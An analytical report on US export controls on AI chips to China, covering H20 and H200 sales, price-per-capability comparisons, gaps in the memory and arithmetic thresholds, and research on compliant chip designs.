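By then the obstacle to H20 sales was the Chinese government. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

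On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for orders that never came. H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, out of total revenue of $57 billion. A 15% share of the H20 sales would have given the US government about $7.5 million.

### The H200: licensed but held up

The H200 went through a similar sequence in 2026, with more money involved. By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

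American licences were not the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House committee in November, of licences approved for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips reached China later.

Beijing began letting in some H200s in August under import licences granted case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. For ten companies, that is up to a million chips, roughly in line with the House records.

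Keeping the chips in Hong Kong was not much of a solution because the city cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there by November, in a report AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). With servers and cooling, that many chips would need about 960 MW, assuming 1.6 MW per thousand chips, as earlier.

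According to a July report by The Information, relayed by AsiaOne, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This division makes technical sense because weaker chips are generally at less of a disadvantage in inference than in training.

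### The $2.4 billion quarter

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In its August forecast, Nvidia had assumed no revenue from sales of data-center processors to China. The company beat the midpoint of that forecast by $7.8 billion, and China accounted for almost a third of the difference. Still, the Chinese sales were only 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter.

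At $25,000 to $35,000 each, the $2.4 billion in revenue would correspond to roughly 69,000 to 96,000 H200s. That is more than the 40,000 that Grunewald estimates have entered the mainland, so some of the chips Nvidia sold are probably in Hong Kong.

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is harder to explain. Even at $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, over six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Kessler had also described exports up to mid-July as trivial. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips, in which case Nvidia would not yet have counted them as sales. Some may have come through other channels, or the estimate may be too high. It comes from two anonymous people, and Nvidia did not comment.

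On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter again excludes Chinese data center revenue (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

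If the Hong Kong figure is even roughly right, Beijing's import limits could be enough to explain the halt, since there is little point in adding to stock that customers can't collect. American politics may also have contributed. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier, and that allegations about his private life had brought closer scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was causing "major changes in our marketplace".

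### What a dollar bought

Press reports from 2024 put the price of an H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 and that of Huawei's Ascend 910B, its main Chinese rival, at about $17,000. The table compares them with the H100, at Epoch AI's estimate of $28,200, and the A800, at the $10,000 implied by the 2023 order. For the H20, it uses the midpoint of the price range. Huawei sells several versions of the 910B, so the table uses commonly quoted figures of 320 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

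| | Price | Per TFLOPS at 16 bits | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | Per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | $10,000 | $32 | $4,900 | $125 |
| H100 | $28,200 | $29 | $8,400 | $353 |
| H20 | $13,500 | $91 | $3,400 | $141 |
| Ascend 910B | $17,000 | $53 | $10,600 | $266 |

Each unit of arithmetic performance cost about three times as much on the H20 as on the H100, while each unit of memory bandwidth cost 60% less. At the H100's price per unit, an H20 would have sold for about $4,200 if buyers had cared only about arithmetic and $33,700 if they had cared only about bandwidth. The actual price is well above the first figure and well below the second, so buyers seem to have valued both.

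To estimate how much each counted, suppose that a chip's price is the sum of a payment for arithmetic and a payment for bandwidth:

price = a × TFLOPS + b × TB/s

The H100 and H20 prices then give a = $19.50 and b = $2,650. Memory bandwidth would account for about $10,600 of the H20's price, or nearly four fifths, and about a third of the H100's.

Two chips will always fit a formula with two unknowns, so it needs testing on others. It gives the A800 a price of $11,500, which is 15% too high but not bad for so simple a rule. It fails for the 910B, which should have cost about $10,500 and sold for $17,000. Even the faster versions, with up to 400 TFLOPS, should have cost only about $12,000. (The formula also can't separate bandwidth from memory capacity, because chips with more of one usually have more of the other.)

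Buyers therefore paid a large premium for the 910B, although its software was less familiar to them. Huawei had trouble making enough chips, and some Chinese customers were under pressure to buy domestic ones. The 910B also has more than twice the H20's arithmetic speed and would be the better chip for training if the software worked equally well. It isn't clear from the prices alone which of these factors mattered most.

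The H20's price was about right for a customer who planned to generate a lot of text and do a little training, which suggests that buyers wanted it for that mix. At 48% of the H100's price, a million H20s cost as much as 480,000 H100s. In the earlier calculation for rollouts and training, they also do as much work as 480,000 H100s if training would take up about 13% of an H100 fleet's time. Zhu and colleagues' price ratio between the H800 and the H20, which comes from inside China, gives a training share of about 22%. A customer who only generated text got a bargain, because an H20 did about 95% of an H800's work for about a third of the price.

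One weakness of these comparisons is that Chinese companies could not legally buy an H100 at $28,200 or any other price, so they never chose between it and the H20 in an open market.

### Prices in 2026

The 2024 formula can also be used to judge later prices. The RTX Pro 5500 has 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and, under the export limits, at most 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. By the formula, such a card would cost at most about $9,600. Chinese buyers are paying $11,400, which is at least 19% more.

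The 6 million cards that Chinese customers have ordered would cost about $68 billion, five times what Nvidia earned from the H20 in its first year. Commercial deliveries are due to start only in the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) forecasts that only 1% of the orders will arrive by early that year. Those cards would bring in less than $700 million.

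Scarcity has raised the H200's price much more. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while the 2024 formula gives about $32,000 for the chip alone. That month, a Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Neither figure proves a sale, because the server price is a quote and the university's notice doesn't confirm delivery.

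Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China can't legally import, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, over three times as much as those with H200s. A B200 has about 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed, so neither explains the whole difference in price. Sellers presumably also charge for the risk of smuggling.

### Do purchases prove that the H20 was useful?

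The main argument that the H20 was more than a token product is the scale and persistence of the orders. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in a year and then increased their spending. These companies had engineers who could measure exactly what the chip did, and were still using it widely more than two years after it went on sale.

In the quarter after the licence requirement, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s, or about 48,000 chips at the Chinese price, to a customer outside China. This sale is better evidence in one respect, because the customer was free to buy uncapped chips. However, Nvidia did not name the buyer or the price, and it had already written off much of its H20 stock, so it could have offered a steep discount and still recovered some money.

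Chinese buyers had few alternatives to the H20, so their purchases are limited evidence of how it compared with an H100. They could not legally buy new H100s or H800s, and Huawei's output was limited. Their orders show that the H20 was worth more than $13,500 to them and better than whatever else they could get for the money. A company with no access to H100s might pay that price even if the H20 did only a fifth of an H100's work.

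Attachment to Nvidia's software is a weaker objection, at least for inference. The H20 had 2.5 times the 910B's memory bandwidth and cost about 20% less, so a buyer who mainly wanted to generate text had good reason to choose it for the hardware alone. Software matters more in explaining why anyone would buy H20s for training. The 910B offered more arithmetic per dollar, but moving a training system to Huawei's chips meant rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Nvidia's sales figures don't separate chips bought for inference from those bought for training.

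Stockpiling is harder to rule out. The jump in H20 sales in early 2025 followed the January release of DeepSeek-R1, which increased demand for inference in China. Buyers also had good reason at the time to expect another ban, which came in April. Either the new demand or the expected ban could have caused the jump. But companies would hardly spend billions on chips they never expected to use, so stockpiling mostly changes when they buy. That makes a single quarter's sales a poor guide to current needs.

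State pressure is the main reason sales are a poor measure of how useful the chips were. The H20 earned Nvidia $4.6 billion in ten weeks of early 2025 but only about $50 million in a whole quarter later that year, though the chip had not changed. Chinese chips were improving, but not nearly fast enough to explain a 99% fall. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were still waiting for H20 deliveries in September. According to Reuters, Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, a much larger change than any in the chips themselves.

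When governments on both sides limit how many chips change hands, the price buyers will pay is better evidence of what the chips are worth to them than the number sold. The H200 is an even clearer example of this. About 40,000 have reached mainland China, roughly as many as the H20s Nvidia sold there in an average two weeks of the H20's first year. Yet the H200 is the stronger chip, and sellers were asking three times as much for it as a year earlier.

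## What the thresholds left unmeasured

An export rule can limit only the quantities it measures, and chipmakers cut very little that the rules did not require. The table compares the main designs. (The MI308's memory is an inference.)

| Chips | What the rules limited | What the chips kept | Work that benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, H800, Gaudi 2 for China | Link speed, if arithmetic was fast | Full arithmetic speed and memory | Pretraining and most inference |
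| H20 | Peak arithmetic speed, performance density | Full NVLink, more memory than the H100 | Rollouts, decode in small batches |
| L20, L2 | Peak arithmetic speed, performance density | 48 and 24 GB of graphics memory | Text generation that can wait |
| HL-328, MI308 | Peak arithmetic speed, performance density | The uncapped chips' memory | Decode, especially with long contexts |
| RTX 6000D, RTX Pro 5500 | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and, reportedly, links | 84 GB of memory, perhaps twice the H20's arithmetic speed | Prefill |
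| H200, MI325X | Ceilings set above both chips | Everything | All AI work |

The main cut that the chip thresholds didn't require was to the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly used.

### Memory before 2025

The largest gap in the thresholds was memory, which neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured. Nvidia could therefore sell a chip with 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100 that still generated text slightly faster than the H100 for a single user.

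Because the thresholds left out memory, compliant chips also became outdated slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPUs' peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s through 2025, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows elevenfold in five years and memory bandwidth less than threefold.

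By 2025, Nvidia's best chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth. Compared with the H200, the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP, by Del Sozzo and colleagues' count, and 1.67 times the bandwidth, so the H200 narrowed the TPP gap far more than the bandwidth gap. They also calculate that a dollar bought 5.16 times as much TPP on a B300 as on an H20. That implies a B300 cost about 4.6 times as much as an H20, so H20s provided 2.3 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

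In 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but exempted HBM already packaged with a processor. The rule covers HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of package, which in practice means most types newer than HBM2. Chinese chipmakers therefore could not freely buy stacks of HBM3, but until April 2025 ordinary Chinese customers could buy an H20, which apparently contained six of them.

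### Links after 2023

The 2023 rule no longer counted the bandwidth of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s. This gap in the rule helped the H20 only modestly. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing a layer, H20s spend 22.3 ms on arithmetic and 1.0 ms on communication. With the H800's slower NVLink, communication would take 2.35 ms, but the layer would take only 6% longer. The slower links add about 30% to the H800's layer time because its arithmetic is much faster.

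A limit on the speed of links between chips affects chips with fast arithmetic the most, and those are the chips the 2022 rule applied it to. Developers such as DeepSeek could still work around the limit.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

TPP is based on a chip's advertised peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates this peak at the boost clock, which the chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its rated power and has to slow down. The H20 probably slows down less than the H100, because it has 15% of the H100's peak matrix speed but 57% of its power limit.

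The H20's TPP, 15% of the H100's, understates how well the chip serves DeepSeek-R1 or generates rollouts and somewhat overstates how well it trains.

Comparisons between different makers' chips are even less reliable, as the MI300X's slow training results show. A regulator could test chips on real programs instead, but then a chip's legal status could change whenever someone improved its software.

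### How much freedom the rules leave a designer

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best chips the rules would allow, rather than examining those that makers sold. The two Princeton researchers identified which design parameters the rules restrict through limits on TPP, performance density and bandwidth between devices, then explored compliant designs and compared their performance in language-model inference.

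Such a search needs a way to estimate a chip's speed without building it. The same Princeton group had already made a tool for this, LLMCompass, introduced in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023). It takes a description of a chip, looks for an efficient way to run a model's calculations on that chip, and estimates the running time and silicon area. The 2025 search probably used this tool or something similar.

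The best compliant designs were 4% better than the baseline at prefill and 27% better at decode. Ning and Wentzlaff call the baseline a "restricted device", which could mean a chip that needs a licence or one already slowed to meet the limits. If the baseline needs a licence, the result is more striking, because compliant designs beat a controlled chip at both stages.

The difference between the two gains makes sense under either reading. Prefill depends on arithmetic speed, which the rules cap, so a better design can only use the permitted arithmetic more efficiently. A designer can speed up decode by improving the memory system, which the 2022 and 2023 tests did not limit.

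Nvidia and AMD seem to have made decoding faster by about this much without designing a new die. For a single request, the H20's memory makes it 19% faster than the H100. If the MI308 kept the MI300X's 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, it would be 58% faster than the H100 and 33% faster than the H20. These are roofline estimates against different baselines, so they don't test the 27% figure directly.

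A new die would have given the makers more freedom. A purpose-built H20 could have had extra cache, which adds no TPP, in place of its disabled cores. Ning's thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, describes the regulations as running counter to how architects normally approach chip design. Architects usually try to get more performance from each square millimetre, but the density limit favours designs that get less.

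The makers had good reason not to design a new die for each rule, because compliant chips tended to stay on sale for only a year or so. A company that started a die when a rule appeared would have risked finishing it after the next rule had made it unsellable.

### What "42.4 times narrower" means

Ning and Wentzlaff also asked how well a threshold predicts what a chip can do. Designs with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can differ widely in how fast they run a language model. When the researchers combined arithmetic speed with limits on the architecture, the distribution of the remaining designs' results was up to 42.4 times narrower than with arithmetic speed alone.

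The table gives the shortest possible decode step for one Llama 3 8B request on chips from the 2023 round. The speeds of the HL-328 and MI308 are estimates that assume their makers stayed just under a TPP of 2,400.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Decode step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI308 | 2,400 | 5.3 | 3.0 ms |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 4.0 ms |
| HL-328 | 2,400 | 3.7 | 4.3 ms |
| L20 | 1,912 | 0.864 | 18.5 ms |
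| L2 | 1,544 | 0.3 | 53 ms |

Among chips with a TPP between 1,500 and 2,400, a decode step can take anywhere from 3 to 53 ms. Among those that also have memory bandwidth between 3.5 and 5.5 TB/s, the times span only 1.3 ms, a range nearly 40 times narrower.

The ratio of 42.4 depends heavily on the job and on how tightly one defines the second limit. For prefill, TPP already predicts the speed of these chips to within a factor of about 1.6, so adding a memory bandwidth limit would improve the prediction much less. The ratio measures how much more predictable performance becomes. It does not mean that a combined limit would make chips 42 times slower or restrict them 42 times as effectively.

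### The case for limiting memory bandwidth

When Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely, Somala argued that it should be restricted because inference depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Somala estimated that GPUs use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

Published results for DeepSeek-R1 fit that estimate. The model needs about 74 billion operations per token, excluding attention, so LMSYS's rate of 2,790 tokens per second requires about 206 TFLOPS, or 10% of the H100's 8-bit peak. A limit on arithmetic therefore removes a lot of capacity that decode was not using. But the H20 lost so much arithmetic speed that its output of DeepSeek-R1 tokens fell well below the H100's, so memory was not the only constraint.

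The RTX 6000D, which was designed to meet a memory bandwidth limit, generates text for a single user at about a third of the H20's speed and falls further behind when both chips' memory is full. Limiting memory bandwidth therefore closed much of the gap that the 2023 rule had left.

Model designers can partly reopen the gap. Somala acknowledges that DeepSeek's attention method makes performance at short and medium context lengths depend more on arithmetic speed. The method needs 512 operations for each byte of cache in 8-bit arithmetic. An RTX 6000D with all the arithmetic speed the rules allow could do about 430 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic would limit its attention step, which it could finish in half the time the H20 takes.

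A full DeepSeek model would still run poorly on these cards. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would fill eight cards and leave no room for caches. An operator would need more than eight, and they would have to exchange data through slow server slots. For this kind of model, the lack of fast links is probably a bigger handicap than the memory limit.

Buyers can also make up for slow memory by buying more cards. The 3 million RTX Pro 5500s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered would have as much total memory bandwidth as about 1.05 million H20s. The order would cost more than $35 billion, while the equivalent H20s would have cost about $14 billion at 2024 prices. On this measure, the limit made bandwidth roughly two and a half times as expensive, but buyers could still get it.

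Supply is the more immediate obstacle. Nvidia expects to deliver only a fraction of the cards Chinese companies have ordered, and renting abroad is getting harder too. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners now face a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

Timing also weakened the limit. Somala warned that a late restriction on inference chips would have little effect for years, because older chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training. Judging by Nvidia's revenue and the chip's price, Chinese companies had bought roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, which the new limit did not affect. Somala guessed that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. LMSYS's best single-request result on H20s in 2026 was 71% of the best published result on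 B300s, though the gap would be far larger with big batches.

### The cost to ordinary products

The argument against further limits is that they restrict products nobody meant to control. Before the 2023 rule, CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* warned that a limit based only on computing power could cover graphics chips for video games, a market worth $40 billion a year. The rule exempted most gaming cards, but Ning and Wentzlaff note that the controls covered flagship consumer products. According to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, the controls also covered some ordinary central processors because designers had begun to build AI circuits into them.

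These effects come from limits on arithmetic. The memory limit has added little to them so far, at least among the products described here. It did force Nvidia to remove some memory from the Chinese version of the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card whose server version exceeds the 1,400 GB/s limit by 14%.

A fixed limit would catch more products over time. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-center GPUs, a card with the L20's 864 GB/s would have a successor above 1,400 GB/s in a little over two years. Graphics memory may improve at a different rate, but a regulator would eventually have to raise the limit or exempt ordinary graphics cards.

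The 2023 exemption also leaves a gap because it depends partly on how a maker markets a chip, which is a poor guide to what the chip can do. Gaming cards can replace data-center chips for some AI work, and IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds evidence that Chinese users already run AI on them.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose basing the limits on architectural features instead, so that makers could design gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. The H20 suggests that this is technically possible. Nvidia cut the chip's matrix arithmetic by 85% but its general 32-bit arithmetic, which graphics relies on, by only about a third. A gaming card with the same changes would keep much of its graphics performance, although many games now use matrix units to sharpen their images.

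### Memory that a DRAM limit does not count

New limits also lead to new products, as Gupta and colleagues predicted, though so far makers have mostly adapted dies they already had.

BIS's January 2026 licence policy limits "total DRAM bandwidth", and this could encourage a more basic design change, toward greater use of SRAM. DRAM is the type of memory in both HBM and graphics cards. SRAM, which processors also contain, is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte, and the policy's ceiling does not cover it.

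Nvidia now has an inference processor that relies on SRAM, the Groq 3 LPU. It has no HBM and is based on technology that Nvidia bought for $20 billion, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). SRAM on the processor die would also help such a chip meet the density limit. But each chip's SRAM holds little data, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. A limit on links between chips would therefore restrict this design more than a limit on DRAM bandwidth.

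It is unclear whether China will get such a chip. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market (carried by The Standard as *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*). One source said the chips were neither downgraded nor made only for China, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May* (2026). Jensen Huang called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

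In August, however, two Nvidia employees said the company planned to ship small batches of a chip tailored for Chinese customers by the end of the year, according to Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*. Several customers had already ordered it. If the chip is a Groq design, it would still have to meet the limits on TPP and performance density, but a ceiling on DRAM bandwidth would not restrict its main memory.
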